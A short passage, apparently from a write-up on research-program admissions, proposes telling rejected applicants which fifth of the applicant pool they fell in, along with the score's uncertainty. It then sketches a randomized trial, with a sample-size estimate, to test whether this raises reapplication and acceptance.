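Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the cut-off. A program that already scores applications could do this with little extra work, for example by telling each applicant which fifth of the pool they were in. The program should also say how uncertain the score is, because a low score might otherwise drive away someone the reviewer misjudged.

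MATS could test whether this works by giving the information to a random half of the people it rejects at the mentor stage, then counting how many in each half reapply and get in. If 40% normally reapplied, MATS would need about 385 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. At 678 people a round, two rounds would be enough. Random assignment would prevent the self-selection that spoils the comparison of new and returning applicants from affecting the result.
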